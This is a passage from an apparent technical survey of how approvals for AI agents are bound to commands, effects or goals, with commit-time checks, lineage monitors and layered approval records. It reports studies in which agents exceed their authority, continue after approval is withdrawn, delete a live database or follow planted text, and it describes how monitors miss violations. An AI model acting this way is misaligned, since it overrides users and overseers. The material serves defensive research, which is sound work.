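steps, where R is the number of pairs in which the second step depends, directly or indirectly, on the first. For ten independent steps R is 0, so the agent rechecks only the broken one. If each step depends on the one before, R is 45 and the average is 5.5. Suppose now that every step in such a chain has its own 20% chance of breaking. The chance that nothing breaks is still 11%, but on average 6.4 of the ten approvals are in doubt instead of two. Some would survive, because a step that the agent rechecks may come out unchanged.

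How much of the plan changes also depends on whether the agent patches it or replans from scratch. In an older experiment that Tewari cites, patching changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, and replanning changed 66.0%. If each of ten steps changed independently at those rates, all ten approvals would still apply 39% of the time after patching and about once in 48,000 times after replanning. The planners in that experiment were not language models, so the difference between patching and replanning is more useful than the exact figures.

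Tewari's model puts a price on these changes. Let *c*ᵣ and *c*ₚ be the costs of computing a patch and a fresh plan, Δ the amount by which the patched plan is worse, and *D*ᵣ and *D*ₚ the number of steps that each adds or removes. If every such change costs other people σ, patching is better when

σ(*D*ₚ − *D*ᵣ) > Δ + *c*ᵣ − *c*ₚ.

Language models are making new plans easier to produce. If producing one took no effort, the only reason to keep an old plan would be that somebody depends on it, for example because they approved it. An agent that takes σ into account would ask for fewer new approvals, but it would sometimes continue with a plan it would not choose if it were starting over.

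An agent can also void an approval by carrying out another approved change first. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, five models each submitted two changes together, both approved when the record was at version 7. The first change moved the record to a new version, so the second approval no longer matched it. LangChain applied the second change anyway in all five cases. With a check at the moment of writing, the service refused the second change in all five, and some of the models then obtained a new approval.

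#### The pull towards standing grants

Every voided approval produces another prompt, usually much like one the administrator has already answered. An "always allow" rule for the deactivation tool would end the interruptions, but it would also approve any later command that deactivates the wrong accounts. The strictest binding can therefore leave the administrator with less control than a looser one would.

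There is some evidence that users respond this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that uninformative prompts, which can number in the hundreds per session, get users into the habit of allowing everything. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the agents rely heavily on asking the user. Often the only alternative was a reviewing model that users had little or no control over.

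A sandbox reduces approval prompts without a standing grant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works for editing and testing code, but not for the administrator's deactivations, which have to take effect outside the sandbox.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, propose authorizing work in stages. The agent explores freely within its existing permissions and requests any expansion separately. A new call that falls within the scope of an earlier decision needs no new approval. The agent could therefore split the deactivation into three requests without asking again, but it would need approval to add five accounts. The record must then describe the scope of the decision as well as the command, which moves it towards effect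 binding.

### Steps that add up

Under effect binding, the agent can split its command into three without asking for approval again. Each batch contains only deactivations from the approved 214, and so do the three together. In general, if E₁ ⊆ E₀ and E₂ ⊆ E₀, then E₁ ∪ E₂ ⊆ E₀, so an agent can't go beyond an approved list by working through it in batches.

An agent that changes its plan can exceed a numerical limit in total even if each action stays within it. Suppose an administrator lets the agent spend up to $100 on software to archive idle users' files. The agent buys a program for $90, discovers that the program can't read the service's export format, and changes its plan to use another program, which also costs $90. Each purchase is under $100, but the administrator meant $100 in all, and the company has paid $180.

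A running total prevents this only if the software keeps one total for each approval, rather than one for each plan. If the count restarts whenever the agent writes a new plan, each revision makes the full $100 available again.

Other effects have no simple total. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which are visible in the proposed call and its arguments, from cumulative violations, which show up only when the call is related to earlier events or to the data behind it. Sending the invoice report is a cumulative violation, since it breaks the user's restriction only because the report came from the raw invoice rows.

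#### The lineage monitor

The software behind their approval display detects such cases by tracking each file's lineage:

1. A recorder outside the agent's control logs each operation, its actual arguments, the resources involved and the observed effects.
2. The monitor updates a graph that shows which items were derived from, copied to or shared with which others.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor works out the combined effect of that action and its history.
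4. It compares this effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

If the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor assumes that the file may contain something from each of them. Writing L(*z*) for the ancestry of *z*, the rule is

L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ).

This keeps a file's sensitive ancestry on record when the agent renames the file or passes it through several steps. The monitor can't decide the invoice case from ancestry alone, because a file of permitted summary totals also descends from the raw rows. It also has to consider how the file was made.

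The "unknown" verdict means that the lineage is incomplete. In the tests, the monitor blocked these actions along with the violations.

Hossain and colleagues gave the monitor 120 checkpoints at which the next action would break the user's restriction. It identified 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It found 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. On 120 matching harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

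They also used it to block actions by two small language models in tasks where planted text steered the agent towards a violation. Unsafe effects fell from 52 of 120 runs to 6 for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

The full monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations. It detected 60.0% without the lineage links and 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps. When it no longer compared effects with the user's own restriction, it detected 37.5% and raised three times as many false alerts, so general warnings about sensitive actions are much less effective than checking effects against a limit the user stated.

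The monitor needs a complete event record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor found only 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking the cases it could not classify lowered completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The 120 violating checkpoints were scripted variants of 24 scenarios, so they are not 120 independent tests. The study did not test agents that reach the same violations through ordinary replanning, though these would leave the same kind of record as agents misled by planted text.

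### A goal that outlives every plan

An approval bound to a goal stays valid however the agent changes its plan. If deactivating idle accounts stops working, the agent could instead lower the licence bill by moving the whole company to a cheaper edition of the service that keeps no file history. The bill would fall and no active user would lose their account. This would satisfy the goal and its one limit, but it would surprise the administrator, who had deactivations in mind.

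The approval remains valid because it puts so few limits on how the agent reaches the goal, and each revision can take the agent further from the method the administrator pictured. An intent object with a "may change" line would rule out the cheaper edition, but the administrator might then have to expand that line when the agent finds that the task needs another change.

#### Measurements of drift

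*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority when no attacker is involved. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to succeed and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent already has the contact record it needs. Some agents also search the private customer history and a manager's mailbox to add detail to the draft. The temptation comes from information that a permitted step returns, so the agent exceeds its authority by extending its plan after seeing that information.

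The most capable of the 13 models went beyond their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of its runs, but did so without overreaching in only 39.9%. Overreaching was rarely necessary, since for 86.18% of the analysed tasks, at least one model run completed the task without crossing a boundary.

These results come from a stress test, and ordinary work would contain fewer temptations. The boundaries also depend on what the designers considered professional conduct. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found that the permitted route was feasible in 70% and the success criteria were valid in 70%.

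Agents tended to collect too much data early or midway through a run, but they expanded the task or continued past its intended end mostly in the second half. This timing matters for approvals because an administrator who watches only the first few steps would miss much of the later expansion and continuation.

Separating planning from execution, so that the plan exists before the agent has an opportunity to overreach, had mixed results. For one Qwen model, using a planner and an executor lowered the overreach rate from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the success rate fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent improvement came from the agent getting less done. For a small Llama model, the same arrangement raised the overreach rate from 12% to 21%.

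Stating limits explicitly helps more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two versions of each harmless request, identical except that only one included text stating what the user consented to. In one scenario, agents asked to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in none of the paired runs with the consent text and 17.1% of those without it. On the full benchmark, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, took out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products.

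On long tasks, the agent may also need reminders of the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a programming agent worked with four models and eight variations of an instructed plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved the agent's success, but a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Holding an agent to an approved plan therefore helps only if the plan is good, which the reviewer may not be able to judge.

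Users complain when agents depart from an agreed plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find accounts of failed delegation in 163,487 Reddit posts. "Execution deviation", a category that includes departing from a plan agreed with the user, made up 763 of 6,623 reported failures, or 11.5%. People post about what annoys them, so this share is weak evidence of how often agents deviate. In a separate study of 73 experienced users, participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

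### Authorizing the agent's own subgoals

A system can let the agent replan freely and still check each new plan against the original task. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) describes a method for this. The person first approves a structured contract for the whole task. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, the states that must never occur, the resources available, any outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing. The agent's explanations of its plan do not count as authorization.

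Suppose the contract for the clean-up requires the agent to move each idle user's files to a manager before deactivating the account. The transfer tool fails, and the agent replaces "transfer the files, then deactivate" with its own subgoal, "make the account inactive". A check against a list of allowed actions would permit the deactivation, even though the files haven't been transferred.

Under Zhu and Wang's method, the agent has to submit the new subgoal with evidence that it fits, before it becomes active. Let *t* be the actions already carried out and L the sequences that the contract permits. Then *t*⁻¹L is the set of ways to continue that are still permitted after *t*. If Kₚ contains the continuations open to the parent goal and K those of the proposed subgoal, the main condition is

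K ⊆ Kₚ ∩ *t*⁻¹L.

The new subgoal may narrow the remaining possibilities but not widen them. The checker also confirms that no continuation passes through a forbidden state, that the subgoal uses no additional resources and drops no obligation, and that completing it still completes the parent's share of the task. A plan that deactivates an account without moving the files fails the check. A plan that uses a different transfer tool could pass if both tools count as producing the same effect under the contract.

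The checker returns one of four results:

- Allow makes the new subgoal active.
- Deny means that the checker found a definite conflict with the contract.
- Reauthorize means that the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the agent prepared its evidence.
- Indeterminate means that the checker can't decide, and it blocks the action.

A second check runs when the agent tries to carry out an action. Changing the contract itself requires the person's approval and starts a new execution.

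To test the method, Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of workflows. The workflows in each pair had the same contract, starting state and tools, but one replanned acceptably and the other drifted. The checker let all 48 acceptable workflows finish. It denied 43 of the drifting ones and sent five back for reauthorization, and no forbidden state occurred. In 38 cases it stopped the drift before the workflow had changed anything.

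A list of permitted actions that kept no record of earlier actions let 33 of the 48 drifting workflows reach a forbidden state. With a stronger check that used the full history and the proposed continuation, none did. That check still allowed 11 drifting workflows to finish, because the sequence of actions it examined did not show that they had used extra resources, relied on outdated evidence or combined subgoals without the required evidence.

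The perfect score shows that the checker correctly applies its rules to cases built to test them. No language model chose the plans, and a person had to put each contract into a form the checker could evaluate. This is hard for open-ended work because the designers have to list the permitted sequences. The sample implementation accepts at most 256 continuations of 64 actions for each goal. It also treats resources as named items, so the $100 limit would need another representation, such as permission for only one purchase.

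The method is most convincing for tasks that organizations repeat in much the same form, such as the administrator's monthly clean-up, because one contract can serve many runs. It is less convincing for an instruction to find some way of saving money on software.

### When an approval lapses halfway

Approvals can also end while the agent is working, because somebody withdraws them or a fact they relied on changes. Santos-Grueiro tested how five models respond to this in 18 tasks on simulated services. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on.

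In the silent condition, the agent got no signal. In the notice condition, it received a factual message with the result of its preparation step. In the third condition, it had a tool for checking the current status but had to decide to use it. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task with a change that was no longer authorized. The services in these runs did not check whether the change was still authorized.

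| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

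Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests as possible security work.

The silent results look worse than they are because the agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. Even for those 14, every model completed more than half of the tasks without authority, counting only answered runs for Fable.

A notice worked well for the three stronger models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in that condition, it had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive, so those failures don't reflect disobedience. The status tool helped only where the model used it, and only GPT used it consistently. If agents are meant to respect a withdrawal, the system should therefore notify them of it.

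A notice can still come too late, so the service has to check the approval again when it acts. In further runs the services made this second check, and the agents had to decide what to do after a refusal. For each model, 42 of the 108 runs with a change left an authorized way to continue, such as rereading a record and requesting approval for its new version. GPT found such a way in 30 of those 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In the other 66 runs, nothing could replace the lost authority, so the right response was to stop.

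Task scores don't measure whether an agent stopped when it should have. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the first change to the database in three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Four of the models made the unauthorized change every time, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because the database ended up as expected.

#### Publishing somewhere else

The same study followed agents through longer programming tasks on OpenHands. The agent had to fix a bug in a software library, test the fix and publish it to production, the version that users rely on. In some runs, the owner silently withdrew the approval for production after the agent had read it. Under the release instructions, the agent should then publish to staging, a separate environment for trying out new versions. Staging had its own approval.

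GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did four such runs with a publishing service that checked the approval. None queried the status before first trying to publish to production, and the service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 runs the agent then published to staging, and in one it stopped. When the service checked only that the code was the expected version, all 12 unauthorized releases reached production, and the code passed its tests every time. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to complete these tasks even with a valid approval, so their runs provide little evidence of how they handle a refusal.

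### When a fallback is legitimate

Publishing to staging was legitimate replanning because the release owner had decided in advance that it was acceptable. The instructions named staging as the fallback, staging had its own valid approval, and production was unchanged. The 11 runs show that agents can follow such an instruction, but not that they can judge for themselves which fallbacks are acceptable.

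That judgment comes up often because agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, as Salerno and colleagues note. Their interviewees described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

A refusal is as ambiguous as an approval. If the administrator answers "no" to the deactivation command, they may object to the command itself, perhaps because the bulk tool has caused trouble before. The agent could then reasonably deactivate the same accounts one at a time. If they object to the effect, because the auditor's account is on the list, no other command that locks the auditor out is acceptable. If they object to the goal, because the company has decided to keep its spare licences, the agent should drop it.

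When a person refuses a command without explaining why, the agent should assume at least that they have refused its effect. If that assumption is too broad, it causes only a delay and another question, whereas an agent that wrongly assumes only the wording was at fault will do what the person has just refused. A system that records refusals can reduce this guesswork by asking the reviewer for a reason and storing it with the decision, so that the agent has to respect it in later plans too.

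The agent also shouldn't define the refused effect too narrowly. If it left the accounts active but reset their passwords, the field that the administrator refused to let it change would stay the same, but the auditor would still be locked out. The agent could still prepare a list of idle accounts for somebody to review, since that changes nothing and needs only ordinary permission to read the records.

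A fallback therefore needs its own approval, but that approval may not be enough. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one path to a goal need not cover another. A reason for refusing one path may also apply to another that is still approved. Suppose the owner withdrew approval for production because the new code wrote customers' passwords to a log. If staging used copies of real customer data, publishing there would cause the same leak, even though the approval for staging was still valid.

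## Combining the three in one approval record

Each binding allows some changes that another would stop. One approval record can hold all three, but its contents then come from several sources: the administrator supplies the approval, the login system supplies the dates, and the agent's software identifies the current plan. At the commit point, the system must establish that these facts together amount to approval of this change.

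Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for this, called commit-time authorization. It requires a complete justification with five parts:

- A live grant: somebody entitled to approve the change has done so and hasn't withdrawn the approval.
- Current premises: the facts that the approval took for granted still hold, such as 90 days without a login.
- Completed dependencies: any steps that had to come first have finished.
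- A binding to the exact effect: the service is about to perform the approved operation, on the approved target, with the approved content.
- An eligible path: the part of the workflow that makes the request is still active, so a helper agent can't carry out a plan that the main agent has cancelled.

The containment check alone allows an account's deactivation even if the file transfer before it has failed. Listing the transfer as a dependency makes the deactivation wait until the transfer succeeds.

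Let *x* = (*s*, *c*), where *s* is the state at the commit point and *c* is the exact effect about to happen. A justification is J = (*g*, P, D, *b*, *e*), with one letter for each of the five parts in the order above. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications available, then

Authorized(*x*, 𝒞) ⟺ there is a J ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(*x*, J),

where

Valid(*x*, J) = Complete(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(D) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*).

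The change may happen if at least one justification contains everything the policy requires, each part comes from a service trusted to supply it, all the parts belong to the same justification, and every part holds at the commit point. A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or the path where they don't matter, but it must always require a grant and a binding. One valid justification is enough, so if two managers each approve a change and one withdraws, the other's approval still authorizes it.

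### Two approvals for one ticket

The requirement that all the parts belong together is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent wants to close support ticket 42. A manager approved the closure when the ticket was at version 7 (approval 3). A customer then added a comment, which moved the ticket to version 8. The manager read the comment and approved the closure again (approval 4), but later withdrew approval 4 and forgot about approval 3.

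| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, the manager gave it at version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the manager withdrew it | Yes |
| Live grant from 3, version from 4 | Yes | Yes |

Neither approval is valid. But a system that checks each part separately finds a live grant in one and a matching version in the other, so it closes the ticket. It acts on a combination that nobody approved, because the manager's only live approval predates the customer's comment.

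Commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part holds. The faulty system checks only that each part holds in some justification, so it can accept parts that come from different justifications. To prevent this, each service signs its fact together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the checker rejects any set with mixed identifiers.

Santos-Grueiro built such a mixture in LangChain. The checker refused it, but a version without the identifier comparison made the change. The mixture appeared only in cases constructed to produce it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this mistake occurs in real systems.

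### Proofs, reservations and delay

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every change the modelled system commits has a complete, valid justification at that moment. The proof assumes that:

- every protected change passes through the checker;
- the check and the change happen as one indivisible operation;
- the policy lists every fact that matters;
- nobody can forge a service's signature.

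The proof that a mixture like the one above can't succeed also assumes that each justification has a unique identifier and that its premise names the version that was current when the approver decided. Two of Santos-Grueiro's prototypes fall outside this part of the proof. One records the version that the agent observed instead of taking it from the approval. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python programs that implement it, and they leave out crash recovery and policy changes.

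Making the check and the change indivisible is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the accounts. The approval service then issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change. The account service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change. If the administrator withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still go ahead until the reservation expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each within ε of the true time, this can happen up to τ + 2ε after issue. A ten-second reservation therefore leaves about ten seconds in which a withdrawal may come too late.

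The full system adds negligible delay compared with the hours or days an approval may wait for a person. Santos-Grueiro tested it against a simpler program that applied the same policy directly. Assembling and checking the justification added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical request. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which the full system added less than one on average.

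### A layered record for the accounts

Commit-time authorization determines whether an approval still applies, but not how broad the approval should be. For the unused accounts, the record could have three layers:

```
GOAL LIMITS     approved by the administrator
  purpose       lower the licence bill
  may change    active: true → false, on this service
  never         an account used in the past 90 days
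  valid         until Friday 17:00

EFFECT BOUND    approved by the administrator
  accounts      1007, 1012, 1031, … (214 accounts)
  emails        none

COMMAND         issued by the gateway for each attempt
  call          deactivate 1007, 1012, … (100 accounts)
  premises      no login on any of them for 90 days
  uses          one
```

Let B be the effect bound, *c* the command that the gateway issued, *a*′ the command about to run and *s*₁ the state at the commit point. The command may run if

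*a*′ = *c*, E(*c*, *s*₁) ⊆ B, and every change in E(*c*, *s*₁) respects the goal limits.

Similar designs exist for each layer. For the outermost one, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a Mission, which is a structured record of the task that a person approved. Many services use the OAuth standard to issue access tokens, which are limited keys to particular resources. An agent may collect many tokens during a task, and the Mission ties them all to what the person authorized.

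The goal limits have to exist in software as well as in the agent's instructions. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies from a live database. It could do this because its database password still worked.

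For the innermost layer, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that issues a single-use permission for each attempt. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks where every important field came from. For example, an error log may supply the name of the file that failed, but the word "approved" in the log doesn't count as an approval. In 400 coding runs, no unauthorized action got past the gate, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

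### When a revised plan goes back to the administrator

In this arrangement, the administrator approves the goal limits and the effect bound, and the gateway produces the commands. The agent can rewrite its commands any number of times without a new approval, provided their effects stay within both.

| Revision on Thursday | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split the work into three requests | The command | Proceeds with three new commands |
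| Leave out the two owners who came back | The command, with a smaller effect | Proceeds |
| Add the five accounts that have become idle | The effect bound | Goes back to the administrator |
| Move the company to a cheaper edition | The goal limits | Goes back to the administrator |
| Continue while the login records are unavailable | Nothing, but the gateway can't check a premise | Waits |

Work on the 212 accounts that are still idle can go ahead on Thursday morning, in batches of 100, 100 and 12. The software computes the part of the new effect outside the bound, E(*a*, *s*₁) \ B, which contains the other five accounts. The administrator then reads five names instead of 217, and is more likely to notice that one of the account holders is on parental leave.

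According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI already show prompts that request one specific expansion of what the agent may do. UT Austin's slides recommend that a blocked action return the reason for the block, the current state and a proposed next request that the software has prepared but not executed.

If the prompt shows only the difference, an agent can ask for five more accounts every day, and the approver will see a series of small requests without seeing how far the task has grown. The prompt should therefore also give the new total and the original number.

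Every expansion also creates a second approval, which brings back the problem with ticket 42. Suppose the administrator approves four of the five accounts on Thursday and withdraws that approval an hour later, while Monday's approval is still in force. If the checker combined Monday's approval with Thursday's longer list, it would deactivate four accounts without authority. Each version of the record therefore needs its own identifier, and every command has to name one version. Zhu and Wang go further and treat any change to the person's contract as the start of a new execution. Actions the agent has already taken carry over only if the new contract explicitly admits them.

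When the goal limits are only a sentence, it is harder to decide whether a step falls within them. *Open World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping* (McGuinness) describes an agent that is preparing a contract renewal and discovers that it needs the customer's billing history from another company's system. Reading the history might be an ordinary part of preparing a renewal or a substantial expansion of the task. A list of permitted data settles this mechanically, but the agent will sometimes prompt for approval when a sensible colleague wouldn't have needed to ask.

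UT Austin's slides set a stricter rule. An approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, "never a goal", and any drift requires a new request. The return of the two owners would therefore void the approval for the other 212 accounts as well. The layered record is more lenient because it lets an effect shrink. But its treatment of goals is largely the same, since the goal limits can block a command but can't authorize one by themselves.

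### Widening an approval in steps

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tested software called ConLeash that lets users widen an agent's permissions gradually. It sits between the agent and tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether it is sensitive, and what kinds of effect the call has, such as reading or deleting. A call runs without prompting the user if all four fall within what the user has already allowed.

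ConLeash can let the user choose how much a permission covers. When an agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow access to a single file in it or to the whole folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also set prohibitions that no later permission overrides, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

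The benchmark had 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that needed a prompt or a refusal. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 calls in those sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's automated approver caught six.

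That comparison favours ConLeash, because Li and colleagues labelled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, while Claude Code's approver judges whether an action is dangerous in itself. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The approver allowed this as an ordinary file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user had given permission only for the first project.

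Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts that cover a whole tool. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. In Yan's study, by contrast, people who wrote rules in advance mostly chose "ask". People may find it easier to set a scope when they can see a concrete request. The figures don't show whether the scopes people chose were narrow enough.

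Zhou and Zhang's staged authorization applies the same idea to planning. Looking around usually takes less access than doing the work, so the agent explores first and uses what it learns to find a plan π that does the job well enough and needs only permissions it already has:

A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G here is the set currently granted. If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much data each one exposes, along with its cost and the effort it demands of the user. If none qualifies, it can request a specific expansion, offer a more modest result or ask what the user wants.

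To find the unused accounts, the exploration would need permission only to read login dates. One plan might compare the dates on the company's own server, and another might send them to an outside analytics service. Both plans find the same accounts, so asking the administrator to approve the second would wrongly imply that the task requires disclosing the dates. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorization as a research direction, not as a tested system.

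### Mistakes that pass every layer

The three layers rely on the same information, so they don't provide three independent chances to catch a mistake. If the dry run overlooks an effect, such as the later deletion of a mailbox, the command's hash still matches, and neither the comparison with the approved list nor the comparison with the goal limits can catch the effect.

A wrong premise passes the checks in the same way. If the login records stop updating on Tuesday, every check still passes on Thursday, and the agent locks out the two people who came back. Santos-Grueiro tested this kind of failure on three systems by having the component that looks up current facts falsely report that the facts were up to date. The preliminary check passed on all three.

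Adding the further premise that the login records are still receiving data would stop the agent, but somebody has to think of it. Three of the 17 repaired failures that Santos-Grueiro collected depended on a fact of this sort, such as the content of a script. Commit-time authorization would check such a fact only if the policy listed it.

Listing everything also causes problems. If the premise were the version number of the whole accounts table, the first batch of deactivations would void the approval for the other two. When Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs try to change the same record at once, each with permission tied to the record's current version, one succeeded and 15 failed. With premises about individual accounts, one batch doesn't void the approval for the others.

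Information can also get lost between layers. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential containing only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential correctly but would deliver any message to anyone. Similarly, the administrator's service might accept any deactivation from the gateway, so the gateway has to enforce the list of accounts itself, and the agent must have no other way to reach the service. The approved effects also need updating when a tool changes, because a new version might forward data to another company while keeping the same name and arguments.

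Software that derives the outermost layer from a request may also make it too wide. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, tested a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate limiting the agent's tools and effects. No unsafe action ran to completion in 306 trials with real models. The system still accepted unsafe authority at a rate of 9% to 27%, but only in drafts that never ran. Removing these cases made the agent much less useful.

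*Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes limits for whole sessions, notes that these limits control what authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but not whether a permitted action is the right one. If the administrator overlooks the auditor's name on Monday, all three layers will allow the action on the auditor's account on Thursday.

### A file edit, a payment and a research task

The three layers needn't be equally detailed. UT Austin's slides base the default on how serious an effect is and whether it is reversible. Local edits run automatically, with a record of what changed. Sending emails and publishing grades require a person to approve the exact action, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the same two criteria and warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very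 fine ones are hard to maintain.

Approval for a reversible file edit should rely mainly on the effect bound. The user names a folder, the software keeps a copy of the old files, and the agent edits freely inside it. Specifying exact commands adds little, because the user can inspect the result and restore the copy. This holds only if the edit has no consequences outside the folder. Some files contain instructions that a build system runs whenever they change, and restoring the old version doesn't undo what the build system did. Edits to those files belong in a stricter category.

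The approval record for a payment needs the exact command, because the amount and payee describe most of the payment's effect and the money may be hard to recover. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes agentic payments as payments made by agents within predefined rules, without a person approving each transaction. The limits in the goal then replace part of the user's role, and the exact command shows that a particular payment stayed within them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, a draft specification, provides evidence of this compliance by linking signed credentials in layers.

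The effect bound still matters for payments because it can limit the total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one. Each helper stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. The software can prevent this by reserving the single purchase for one helper before it acts. Retries are harder to handle, because after a timeout an agent may split the order or try another shop, and an idempotency key can't link the new request to the old one.

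In open-ended research, nobody can list the effects in advance, so the approval has to rely mostly on limits on the goal. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent decide what to measure next on a real chemistry instrument. A researcher first approved the objective, the method, the permitted samples and a budget of 20 injections, each measuring one sample. At one point the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. Ordinary software checked every request and refused or deferred 12 during 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample that was already waiting.

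The size of the budget also seemed to affect how the agent worked. In simulated repeats with stored measurements, it usually reached the best of the 28 samples at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 on average. When it had enough injections to measure every sample, it went through them in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that a generous limit can slow the search.

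About 20 minutes after approving the real campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the budget to 30 injections. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new budget went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The agent used 20 injections, which the original approval would have covered.
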